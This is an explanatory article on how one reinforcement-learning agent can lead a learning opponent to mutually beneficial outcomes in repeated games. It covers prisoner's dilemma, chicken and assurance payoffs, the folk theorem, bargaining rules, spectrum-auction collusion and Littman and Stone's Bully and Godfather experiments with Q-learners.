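# Leading a learning opponent to a mutually beneficial outcome in multi-agent reinforcement learning

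## Repeated games between agents that learn

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error while other agents do the same. Each agent receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, but in most situations the agents' interests partly overlap. Two firms, two bidders in an auction or two self-driving cars at a junction can both do well or both do badly, depending on what each learns to expect of the other. Agents that only adapt to one another often settle on an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. One remedy is for one agent to lead. It picks an outcome that is good for both and acts so that the other agent, pursuing only its own reward, learns to do its part.

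Researchers mostly study the problem in repeated games. In a stage game, each player picks one action without seeing the other's choice, and a payoff table determines what each receives. In a repeated game, the same players play the stage game over and over. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or to a probability for each action. "Always defect" is a policy, and so is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous action. To compare long streams of payoffs, a player either takes the average per round or applies a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

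### Three stage games

The examples come from *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002), an early study of how one learning agent can lead another. In every game, the players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so the games differ only in the payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

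| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Defect | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance (stag hunt) | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is hard because each player is tempted to defect. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get 1 each. Being certain that the other player will cooperate does not help, because defecting yields the most in that case. The usual definition of the repeated game, which *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also uses, adds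 the condition that twice the mutual-cooperation payoff must exceed the sum of the two players' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects (here 6 against 5). This rules out games in which the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each player's best choice is the opposite of the other's. A driver who can convince the other that it will never swerve gets 3.5, but if both try this, each gets 1.

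In the assurance game, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. A player who doubts that the other will cooperate may defect, because cooperating alone gives a payoff of 0, while defecting always gives at least 1. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other player cooperates more than half the time.

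### What a player can secure and what a leader can take

A best response is the behaviour that earns the most against an opponent whose behaviour stays fixed. In a repeated game, the opponent's behaviour is a whole policy, which changes what the best response is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to someone who always defects is to defect. The best response to tit-for-tat with γ at 0.9 is to cooperate, because cooperating throughout earns 30, while defecting throughout earns 14 and alternating between the two earns about 26.

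A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome improves one player's payoff without lowering the other's. An equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal. Repeating the game does not help if both players know which round is the last. They defect in that round because cooperation cannot be rewarded later. Since both expect this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Work on repeated games therefore usually assumes an unbounded or unknown number of rounds.

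Two more quantities matter for leading. The security level is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. The Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most that a leader can earn by committing to a single action or mixture of actions when the follower then plays its best response. The values for the three games are as follows.

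| Game | Security level | One-round equilibria without randomising | Stackelberg value | Follower's payoff under that commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | One defects, the other cooperates | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Assurance | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect | 3 | 3 |

(Chicken and assurance each have one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds. It pays 2.25 in chicken and 1.5 in assurance.)

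In assurance, a leader that commits to cooperating removes the follower's doubt, and both get 3. In chicken, a leader that commits to defecting gets 3.5, and the follower does best to cooperate, which pays it 1.5 instead of 1. But 1.5 is also the follower's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the leader does. The outcome is therefore not mutually beneficial in the sense used here, which requires each player to get more than its security level. Mutual cooperation meets that requirement in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader can't get the follower to cooperate by committing to a fixed action or mixture, because the follower's best response is always to defect. The leader needs a policy that reacts to what the follower does.

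### Two learning rules and the assumption behind them

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total discounted payoff that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best-looking action from then on. After receiving a payoff r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves the entry towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

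Here the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, in case an action it rarely takes has become better. In a repeated game, the designer also chooses what counts as the state. The state can be the last round's actions, or it can be empty, in which case the agent learns only one number for cooperating and one for defecting.

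Policy-gradient methods do without the table and directly adjust the policy's parameters, often the weights of a neural network, which set the probability of each action. Murphy (2025) describes the basic version, REINFORCE, in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays for a while, adds up the discounted payoffs that followed each action, and shifts the parameters to make actions followed by high payoffs more probable. The size of each shift is proportional to the total payoff that followed the action. Averaged over many plays, the shifts move the parameters in the direction that increases the expected total payoff fastest.

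Both rules are sound when the environment is fixed. Tabular Q-learning, for instance, provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. With a second learner, the environment is no longer fixed because, as Murphy shows, the transition probabilities one agent faces depend on the other agent's policy, which is changing. In the model of *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026), a learner faces a fixed environment at any single moment, made up of the game and the opponent's current policy. That environment may change by the next moment, partly because of what the learner itself just did.

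A follower is an agent that adapts towards a best response and ignores its own effect on the opponent. The most common follower is the naive learner, which runs ordinary reinforcement learning as if the opponent were part of the environment. A leader chooses its behaviour based on how the opponent will adapt to it.

### How two followers reach mutual defection

Suppose that two naive learners play the prisoner's dilemma without memory. One cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player's expected payoff per round is

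U = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

A policy-gradient learner computes how its payoff U changes with its own probability of cooperating, p, while the other player's probability, q, is held fixed. The slope is −(1 + q), which is negative for every possible q, so the learner cooperates a little less. The other learner makes the same calculation and does the same. Each change would raise the learner's own payoff if the other player did not change too. But a player gains at most 2 per unit of cooperation it withdraws, while the other player loses at least 3, because the slope of U in q is 4 − p. If both start at one half, each earns 2.25. Each earns about 1.69 once both have fallen to a quarter, and 1 at zero.

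This calculation omits the opponent's response. If q responds to p, the full effect of p on U is −(1 + q) + (4 − p)·dq/dp, where dq/dp is the rate at which the opponent's cooperation changes with the player's own. A follower treats dq/dp as zero. If dq/dp were 1, the total would be 3 − p − q, which is always positive, so the same selfish player would cooperate more. Much of the work on leading involves estimating the dq/dp term or choosing a policy that creates it.

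Pairs of Q-learners also tend to settle into mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Littman and Stone ran pairs of them for 30,000 rounds with γ at 0.9 and both α and ε at 0.1, averaged the last 5,000 rounds, and repeated each pairing 100 times. Two memoryless Q-learners earned 1.179 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. A pair that always defected except when exploring at random would earn about 1.15, so the outcome was almost entirely mutual defection. Learners that remembered their own previous action earned 1.204. In the other two games, the memoryless pairs had trouble coordinating. They averaged 1.431 in assurance and 2.452 in chicken, with large differences between runs, because each pair drifted to one equilibrium or another more or less by chance. Following works well where self-interest already leads to the good outcome. In a fourth game, deadlock, where cooperating always gives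 the higher payoff, the same learners averaged 2.804.

Naive learners do not always end up defecting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), simulations of Q-learners across a family of prisoner's dilemmas, with 1,000 runs per setting, produced lasting defection only at low values of the parameter g that sets the payoffs. At high values the agents cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles. When the estimated value of cooperating fell below that of defecting, both agents switched to defecting. The estimate for defecting then collapsed almost at once, and both went back to cooperating. These agents had no memory of past play, so retaliation cannot explain the cooperation. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how mutual defection can sustain itself, because a learner that occasionally experiments against a player that mostly defects finds that defecting is best.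 Pairs escaped mutual defection fairly often at some settings, but in one run the disorderly phase that followed lowered both players' estimates so much that they returned to a long spell of defection.

Agents that remember past rounds can reach more outcomes. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that a Q-learner playing against itself, with the last round as its state, can converge to Pavlov, a policy that cooperates after a round in which both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. Always defecting is also a fixed point of the same process. Whether two followers cooperate therefore depends on payoffs, exploration rates and starting estimates that neither chose with the other in mind, so relying on them to cooperate seems unwise.

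### Threats and offers without messages

People who want to escape a bad equilibrium usually negotiate explicitly, exchanging messages such as proposals, promises and warnings outside the moves of the game. Some artificial agents do this too. Murphy describes Cicero, a system for playing the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy, which combined a language model that wrote and interpreted messages with reinforcement learning and a model of the other players' intentions.

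In implicit negotiation, players communicate only through their moves. A player makes an offer by cooperating and carries out a threat by defecting after the other player defects, and the other player learns of both from its payoffs. According to Littman and Stone, a threat works only if the threatening agent conveys what it will do if the other does not comply and convinces the other that it will do it. They add that the receiving agent must be able to work out that it is better off complying. A Q-learner with no memory cannot connect a punishment with the action that caused it, which limits what any leader can teach it.

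### The two-item auction

Implicit negotiation is of practical interest where talking is impossible or, as in many auctions, illegal. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies, many of them at once. One auction that closed in January 2001 raised over $16 billion. The law treats explicit communication between bidders as collusion, but bidders found ways round this. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes "code bidding", in which a bidder used the last few digits of a bid to give the number of another market, signalling to a rival which licence to leave alone. Bidders also retaliated by pushing up the price of a licence that the rival wanted. The published version of the paper examines one such auction and reports that only a small fraction of bidders commonly used these tactics, but that those bidders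 won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it overall.

*FAucS* (Csirik, Littman and colleagues, 2001) describes a simulator of these auctions for automated bidders, which Littman and Stone had built with two colleagues while working at AT&T Labs. Littman and Stone's two-item example reduces the situation to a stage game. Every day two players bid for items A and B, each worth $4 to either player. Bidding starts at $1 and stops at $3. The only bidder for an item gets it for $1, a profit of $3. If both players bid for it, the price rises to $3 and the winner is chosen at random, so each expects half of a $1 profit, or $0.50. One player can bid on only A or on both items, and the other can bid on only B or on both.

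If each bids on one item, each makes $3. If both bid on both items, each expects $0.50 per item, or $1 in total. If only one bids on both, that bidder makes $3.50 and the other makes $0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 0.5, 3.5, 1) in place of (3, 0, 5, 1). It is particularly lopsided because bidding on the second item always gains the bidder $0.50 and costs the rival $2.50, whatever the rival does. Two followers would both bid on the second item and end up with $1 a day. Auction theorists call the alternative, in which each bidder holds back, demand reduction. A bidder could enforce it without communicating, by bidding only on its own item for as long as the other does the same.

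"Mutually beneficial" refers only to the two players. In the auction, their extra profit comes at the seller's expense. The FCC later restricted bidders to a menu of fixed increments, which makes coded bids harder to place.

### What a designer has to decide

Someone who wants to build an agent that leads has to answer a series of questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Which outcome should the agent aim for? It has to pay the other player more than that player can secure alone, and several outcomes may qualify with very different splits.
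2. What policy makes that outcome the follower's best response, and can this follower remember enough to notice?
3. Is the opponent a follower at all? An agent facing a stranger has to decide whether to lead or to follow, and when to change its mind.
4. If the designer knows the opponent's learning rule, how far can the agent steer it, and what stops the agent from steering it to a bad deal?
5. If no ready-made policy will do, how can an agent learn from experience to account for its effect on what the opponent learns?
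6. Does that training have to follow the opponent's learning step by step, or can it work directly with the opponent's best response or its estimates of value?
7. What happens if the other player is leading too? Two players who both commit to defecting in chicken get 1 each.
8. How would anyone check that both players gained, compared with what, and against which opponents?

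## Choosing an outcome both players will accept

A leader needs a target outcome before it can make threats or offers. If it knows both players' payoffs, it can find candidate outcomes with a short calculation. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, by Munoz de Cote and Littman, describes the ingredients of this calculation.

1. Compute both security levels. Together they form the disagreement point, which is what the players can still count on if they reach no understanding and each defends itself.
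2. Draw the set of achievable average payoffs. Each cell of the payoff table is a point. By alternating between two cells, the players can reach any average on the straight line between them, so the set is the whole area that the points enclose.
3. Keep the points that give each player more than its security level.
4. Pick one of these points and back it with a threat. If the follower stops doing its part, the leader switches to the actions that hold the follower to its security level.

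In the prisoner's dilemma, with the leader's payoff first, the corners of the set are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), and the disagreement point is (1, 1). Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do many other arrangements. If the follower always cooperates and the leader cooperates every other round, the leader averages 4 and the follower 1.5, so both get more than 1. The leader can defect more often, up to two rounds out of three, where it averages 4⅓ and the follower averages 1, no more than at the disagreement point.

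Chicken shows why the third step requires more than the security level. The lopsided outcome of 3.5 and 1.5 leaves the follower at its security level, so the leader can't threaten it with anything worse. Littman and Stone call a pair of fixed policies targetable if it gives both players more than their security levels. Mutual cooperation is the only targetable pair of single actions in chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and assurance. Littman and Stone's strategy Godfather, which the next section covers, enforces a targetable pair.

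### The folk theorem

This procedure is based on the folk theorem. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the version for players who care about their long-run average payoff. If the players can achieve a pair of average payoffs that gives each of them at least its security level, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has exactly those payoffs.

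The proof constructs the equilibrium by having both players follow a fixed sequence of actions that produces the desired average payoffs. If one player deviates, the other switches permanently to the actions that hold the deviator to its security level. A gain from one round doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds, so the deviator averages at most its security level. It was already getting at least that much by following the sequence, so neither player can gain by deviating.

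The theorem excludes few outcomes, so a leader still needs some other reason to prefer one target over the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 4⅓. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as is the lopsided outcome in chicken, because the theorem only requires each player to get at least their security level. Munoz de Cote and Littman consider the possibly infinite number of equilibria a conceptual drawback.

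In these equilibria, players never carry out their threats. Players who can reason about each other's policies can still take the threats into account, but a learner knows only what it has experienced. *Testing threats in repeated games* (Spiegler, 2005) proposes an equilibrium concept in which players can justify their beliefs only by events that happen in equilibrium, so they test every threat that keeps them from acting short-sightedly. A Q-learner does something similar when it explores by defecting. Permanent punishment would be a poor choice against such a follower, because the first test would end cooperation for good.

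### Computing an equilibrium

Researchers know of no efficient method that finds a Nash equilibrium in every game played once. The two-player problem is easier when the game is repeated. In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2005) used the folk theorem to build an algorithm that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

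Most of the algorithm's work is computing the players' security levels. For each player, it solves an imaginary zero-sum game in which the opponent tries only to minimise that player's payoff. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, solves this game efficiently. The solution gives the player's security level, the defensive strategy that guarantees it, and the attack strategy the opponent can use to hold the player to it. The algorithm then looks for a mixture of outcomes that gives both players a higher payoff than their security levels. Finally, it writes the plan as a finite-state strategy, a small machine that steps through the agreed actions and switches to the attack strategy if the other player deviates.

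Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the method to stochastic games, in which each round is a series of moves through different states. They tested it on grid games, where two players walk towards goals and can block each other. A payoff table listing every strategy for such a game would be infinitely large, so the algorithm searches the achievable set without writing it out. It treats the two players as one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and it tries different weights to approach the target point. Each step at least halves the area left to search. If the players cannot both gain, they use their defensive strategies. On the grid games, the resulting strategies had higher total payoffs than those of competing algorithms.

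Andersen and Conitzer point out that the leader's punishment only has to be harsh enough to make the other player regret deviating. Their algorithm picks a few actions at random, punishes by mixing evenly among them, and then scans the payoff table for a cell that pays every player at least what it would get under punishment. If all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, mixing over enough actions leaves the punished player with little more than ½. About one cell in four pays both players more than ½, so the scan soon succeeds. In tests on 18 families of two-player games, the algorithm beat linear programming in eight and lost in ten. Some of the ten were zero-sum or close to it, and in such games the punishment has to be close to the harshest possible.

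With three or more players, even finding the harshest joint punishment is NP-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist. The guarantees in this section therefore apply only to two-player games.

### How patient the follower has to be

The folk theorem above uses long-run averages, but most reinforcement learners discount future payoffs. The threat works on a discounting follower only if the discounted value of what it will lose later exceeds what it can gain now.

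Take tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. A follower that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, when the leader punishes it. If it had cooperated in both rounds, it would have had 3 and 3. After the two rounds, it is in the same position either way. Cooperating is therefore at least as good only if

3 + 3γ ≥ 5 + 0·γ, which means γ ≥ 2/3.

With γ at 0.6, the follower does best by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns it about 7.8 in total, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation.

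Permanent punishment works on less patient followers than tit-for-tat does. If a single defection makes the leader defect forever, the follower compares 3/(1 − γ) from cooperating with 5 + γ/(1 − γ) from defecting, and cooperating is at least as good if γ ≥ 1/2. But a follower can't test this threat without permanently ending cooperation, whereas tit-for-tat allows cooperation to recover after a defection.

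The discount factor can also represent uncertainty about how long the game will last. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of firms bidding for city contracts, where δ is the probability that another contract follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a threshold of 2/3 corresponds to an expected three rounds.

For a deal that pays the follower the same amount u in every round, there is a general formula. Let d be the most that the follower can get by deviating for one round, and v its security level, to which permanent punishment then holds it. The deal is stable if

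γ ≥ (d − u)/(d − v).

In the two-item auction, holding back pays $3, deviating pays $3.50 and the security level is $1, so the threshold is 0.2 and the bidders can easily sustain their understanding. The leader also has a selfish reason to be generous. The threshold rises towards 1 as u falls towards v, so a leader that offers the follower barely more than its security level needs an almost perfectly patient follower.

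### What a leader takes if nothing stops it

Cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is the last. A leader that can commit to its whole policy in advance avoids this, because it can commit to cooperating in the final rounds even though defecting would give it a higher reward. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, work out the best such commitment when the follower knows the leader's policy and plays a best response to it.

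The first step is a linear program whose variables are the fractions of rounds the players spend in each cell of the payoff table. It maximises the leader's average payoff, subject to the follower's average being at least its security level. No policy, however complicated, can earn the leader more than this optimum, because a follower that got less than its security level would not be playing a best response.

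The leader then has to turn the fractions into a schedule. Collina and colleagues put the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds last, and the leader punishes any deviation for the rest of the game. The follower accepts the bad rounds because deviating would lose it the good ones still to come. The last round gives the follower its highest payoff in the table, so it has no reason to deviate at the end.

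The table applies this to a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The middle two policies come from Collina and colleagues, and the last follows their construction.

| Leader's commitment | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 100 |
| Cooperate until the follower defects, then always defect | 297 | 302 |
| Defect for 50 rounds, then cooperate for 50, but always defect once the follower has defected | 397 | 152 |
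| Defect for 66 rounds, then cooperate for 34, and always defect if the follower leaves the schedule | 429 | 104 |

Under the last policy, the follower cooperates for 99 rounds, getting nothing in 66 of them, and defects in the final round. It does so because this earns it 104, while defecting from the start would earn it 100. The leader averages 4.29, close to the upper limit of 4⅓.

The follower gains 4 points over the whole game and the leader gains 329. This is extortion, in which cooperating is the follower's best response but most of the gain goes to the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower can't do worse than mutual defection, because its payoff there is already its security level. But Collina and colleagues note that in some simple games, the follower does arbitrarily worse on average under the leader's best commitment than if the players had met only once.

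A designer who wants the follower to gain can tighten the condition in the linear program. If the follower must average at least 2 per round instead of 1, the leader's limit falls from 4⅓ to 3⅔, still more than it gets from mutual cooperation. The calculation works for any minimum the players can achieve, but it doesn't determine which minimum is fair.

### Rules for dividing the gain

In the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and assurance, the usual bargaining rules all select mutual cooperation, because the games are symmetric. The rules select different outcomes when one player has more at stake than the other.

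Suppose that in every round, the leader and the follower each choose project A, project B or neither. A project goes ahead only if both choose it. Project A gives the leader 2 and the follower 5, and project B gives the leader 10 and the follower 1. Otherwise, both get 0. Either player can hold the other to 0 by choosing neither project, so both security levels are 0. By mixing the projects, the players can reach any pair of average payoffs on the line between (2, 5) and (10, 1).

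| Rule | Schedule | Leader | Follower | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Always B | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Nash bargaining product | A and B equally often | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Equal gains | A three times for each B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The largest-sum rule maximises the total payoff, regardless of how it is divided. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over their security levels, so it avoids outcomes in which either gain is close to zero. The equal-gains rule maximises the smaller of the two gains. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm searches for the outcome this rule selects, which they call the egalitarian point and describe as the fairest of the Pareto-efficient solutions.

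For learning agents, the units of reward matter as much as the idea of fairness. A designer can multiply an agent's rewards by 3 without changing which policies are best for it. If the follower's rewards are tripled, project A gives the players 2 and 15, and project B gives them 10 and 3. The largest-sum rule switches from B to A, and under the equal-gains rule, the players now choose B in 65% of rounds instead of 25%. The Nash product still selects an even split between the projects, because tripling the follower's rewards triples every product. Equal gains and largest sums therefore make sense only if the two reward scales are comparable, such as when both players count profits in dollars. Where the scales are arbitrary, the Nash product looks like the better default.

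Each rule gives a target that a threat of refusal can sustain. If both players tried to lead using different rules, they would aim at different targets.

### Side payments

In the project game, equal gains total only 8 per round, while project B produces 11. If one player can pay the other, they can choose the most productive outcome and agree separately on how to divide the gains.

The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, which Adam and Ehud Kalai introduced, is one way to calculate the payment. It splits every pair of payoffs (a, b) into two parts:

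(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, −(a − b)/2)

The part with (a + b)/2 is a team game, in which both players receive the same amount. The part with (a − b)/2 is a zero-sum game, which measures each player's advantage over the other. The coco value is the highest payoff in the team game plus the payoff in the zero-sum game when both players play it as well as possible.

In the project game, project B has the highest combined payoff, an average of 5.5 per player. The zero-sum game has a value of 0 because either player can refuse, so the coco value is 5.5 for each player. To reach it, they always choose B and the leader pays the follower 4.5 per round. Both get more than the 4 each they would get by equalizing gains without payments. The leader gets slightly less than the 6 it would get by maximizing the Nash product without payments, so not every leader would choose this division.

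The zero-sum part gives more to the player with the better alternative. If the leader earned 2 on its own whenever no project went ahead, the zero-sum game would be worth 1 to the leader. The coco value would then be 6.5 for the leader and 4.5 for the follower, so each would get 4.5 more than its security level.

The coco value assumes that the players can make binding agreements and that a unit of payment is worth the same to both. Without a binding agreement, the payment is another promise that a threat must enforce. In the original project game, a leader that kept its full 10 would gain an extra 4.5 in that round. If the follower then refused all further projects, paying would be worthwhile only for a leader with γ of at least 0.45.

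### When the opponent's payoffs are unknown

A leader can work out its security level from its own payoffs, but every other step also requires the follower's payoffs. Without them, the leader can't tell whether a target would benefit the follower, which actions would punish it, or how large a payment would be fair. The leader may then offer a bad deal and mistake the follower's refusal for stubbornness.

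Collina and colleagues use a simple pricing game to prove that this ignorance can lead to substantial losses. The leader sets a high or a low price, and the follower decides whether to buy. The leader gets 1 if the follower buys at the high price and 0 otherwise. The follower may be one of two kinds of buyer, illustrated here with one choice of numbers.

| Follower | Buys at the high price | Buys at the low price | Does not buy |
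|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant buyer | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Eager buyer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the leader knows the buyer is eager, it can always charge the high price and earn 1 per round, provided the buyer settles ties in the leader's favour. If it knows the buyer is reluctant, it can charge the high price one time in ten, which earns it 0.1 per round and lets the buyer break even. A leader that doesn't know the buyer's payoffs can't distinguish a reluctant buyer from an eager one imitating it. To earn 56% of the possible 0.1 from a reluctant buyer, the leader must sell at the low price in at least half of all rounds. An eager buyer can then get at least 0.5 per round by imitation, which leaves the leader with at most 0.5 instead of 1. No policy can therefore guarantee the leader more than about 56% of the informed leader's payoff whichever buyer it faces. This share falls towards one half as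 the reluctant buyer's gain from the low price shrinks.

A leader can sometimes infer the follower's payoffs from the way it learns, as described in the section on steering a known learning rule. Another approach is to look for a pair of learning algorithms that are themselves in equilibrium. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) require that the algorithms reach the desired payoffs within a polynomial number of rounds and that, after that many rounds, neither player would have gained by switching to a different algorithm. They prove that such pairs exist for repeated games with perfect monitoring, where each player sees everything that happens in each round, and that one version maximises the players' total payoff. With imperfect monitoring, such a pair does not always exist.

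## Leading with a fixed strategy

Once a leader has a target, the simplest way to reach it is to play by one fixed rule for the whole game and leave the learning to the follower. Littman and Stone tested two such rules. Bully repeats a single action until the follower adjusts to it. Godfather plays its half of a target pair and punishes the follower for not playing the other half.

### Bully

Bully works out its action from the payoff table before the game starts.

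1. For each of the leader's actions, find the follower's best response.
2. Look up the leader's payoff in the resulting cell. If the follower has several equally good responses, assume the one that is worst for the leader.
3. In every round, play the action for which this payoff is highest.

| Game | If the leader cooperates | If the leader defects | Bully's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Follower defects, leader gets 0 | Follower defects, leader gets 1 | Defect |
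| Chicken | Follower defects, leader gets 1.5 | Follower cooperates, leader gets 3.5 | Defect |
| Assurance | Follower cooperates, leader gets 3 | Follower defects, leader gets 1 | Cooperate |

Bully is a Stackelberg commitment restricted to single actions. It uses the follower's payoffs only to predict its response, so the follower's payoff depends on the game. In chicken, the follower gets no more than its security level. In assurance, it gets the best payoff in the table.

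### Godfather

Godfather also starts from the payoff table, but its behaviour depends on what the follower does.

1. Find the policy that holds the follower to its security level.
2. Pick a targetable pair of actions.
3. Play the leader's half of the pair in the first round.
4. After each round, check whether the follower played its half. If it did, play the leader's half in the next round. If it did not, play the punishing policy in the next round.

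In the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and assurance, the targetable pair is mutual cooperation and the punishing policy is to defect, so Godfather is tit-for-tat in all three games. In chicken, it punishes even though this lowers its own payoff. If the follower keeps defecting, Godfather defects and gets 1, when it would get 1.5 by cooperating.

In chicken and assurance, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that defects once and then returns to cooperation does worse than one that cooperates throughout. Over the two rounds, it gets 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 in chicken and 2 + 0 = 2 in assurance, instead of 6. One round of punishment is enough in all three games if the follower is reasonably patient.

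It isn't enough in every game. Stone and Littman, in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, the slides of a talk about the same work, apply Godfather to this game, in which the leader picks the row:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Bottom | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

The security levels are 2 for the leader and about 2.71 for the follower, so Top and Right, which give the leader 6 and the follower 3, form a targetable pair. Bully would play Bottom here, getting 2 and giving the follower 5. Godfather can aim for 6 because it can threaten to hold the follower to about 2.71 by playing Top with probability 4/7 and Bottom with probability 3/7.

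But a follower that alternates between Left and Right gets 4 when the leader plays Top and about 2.57 when the leader punishes. Its average is 3.29, more than the 3 it gets by complying, while the leader's average drops from 6 to about 4.1. The leader can remove the follower's advantage from alternating by punishing for four rounds. The follower then gets at most 4 + 4 × 2.71, or about 14.9, over five rounds, compared with 15 for complying.

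In some games, no single cell pays both players more than their security levels. According to Stone and Littman, either such a game has an equilibrium in which neither player gets less than its security level, or the leader can use threats to keep the players to a fixed sequence of two cells. In symmetric games, the players alternate between the two cells.

### How Q-learners respond

Littman and Stone paired each leader with two kinds of Q-learner. Q0 has no memory, and Q1 remembers its own previous action. They used the same set-up as for pairs of followers, with 100 runs of 30,000 rounds. The table gives the average payoffs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets where it was large.

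| Game | Q0 with Q0 | Bully with Q0 | Bully with Q1 | Godfather with Q0 | Godfather with Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.179 (0.115) | 1.202 | 1.198 | 1.383 (0.324) | 2.947 |
| Chicken | 2.452 (0.703) | 3.375 | 3.374 | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| Assurance | 1.431 (0.760) | 2.850 | 2.850 | 1.387 (0.683) | 2.805 |

In the four columns with a leader, the numbers match the leader's payoff. The learners picked a random action in 10% of rounds, so they played the action they considered worse about 5% of the time. In chicken, a constant defector facing such a learner gets 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, exactly the reported figure. The learner gets about 1.475, slightly less than its security level because it sometimes explores at random. Against Bully in assurance, the learner gets about 2.95, which is more than the leader gets. Godfather copies the follower's moves in these games,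 so leader and follower get almost identical average payoffs.

The prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly how memory helps the follower. Q1's state is its own last action, and that action determines what Godfather does next. Q1 therefore faces a fixed problem with two states, which Q-learning can solve. With γ at 0.9 and no exploration, the correct Q-values are as follows.

| Q1's previous action | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting now |
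|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 |
| Defected | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 |

Cooperating is better in both states, though only slightly after a round of cooperation. Defecting increases the learner's immediate reward by 2 but puts the learner in a state worth 3 less.

Q0 has only one state, so it adds the same future value to its estimates for both actions and can compare them only by their immediate rewards. The punishment for defecting comes one round later and is attributed to whichever action Q0 takes then. If Q0 cooperates after defecting, the leader defects and Q0 gets 0, which makes cooperation look bad.

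In assurance, the starting point therefore decides the outcome. A Q0 learner that is already cooperating gets 3 per round and keeps cooperating. One that is defecting gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so it keeps defecting. The average of 1.387 and the large spread are roughly what one would expect if a fifth of the runs settled on cooperation and the rest on defection. Bully does much better with the same learner because it always cooperates, so Q0 always gets more by cooperating too.

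A threat therefore works only on a learner that can connect the punishment to its own earlier action. A constant action doesn't require the follower to make this connection, but it can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

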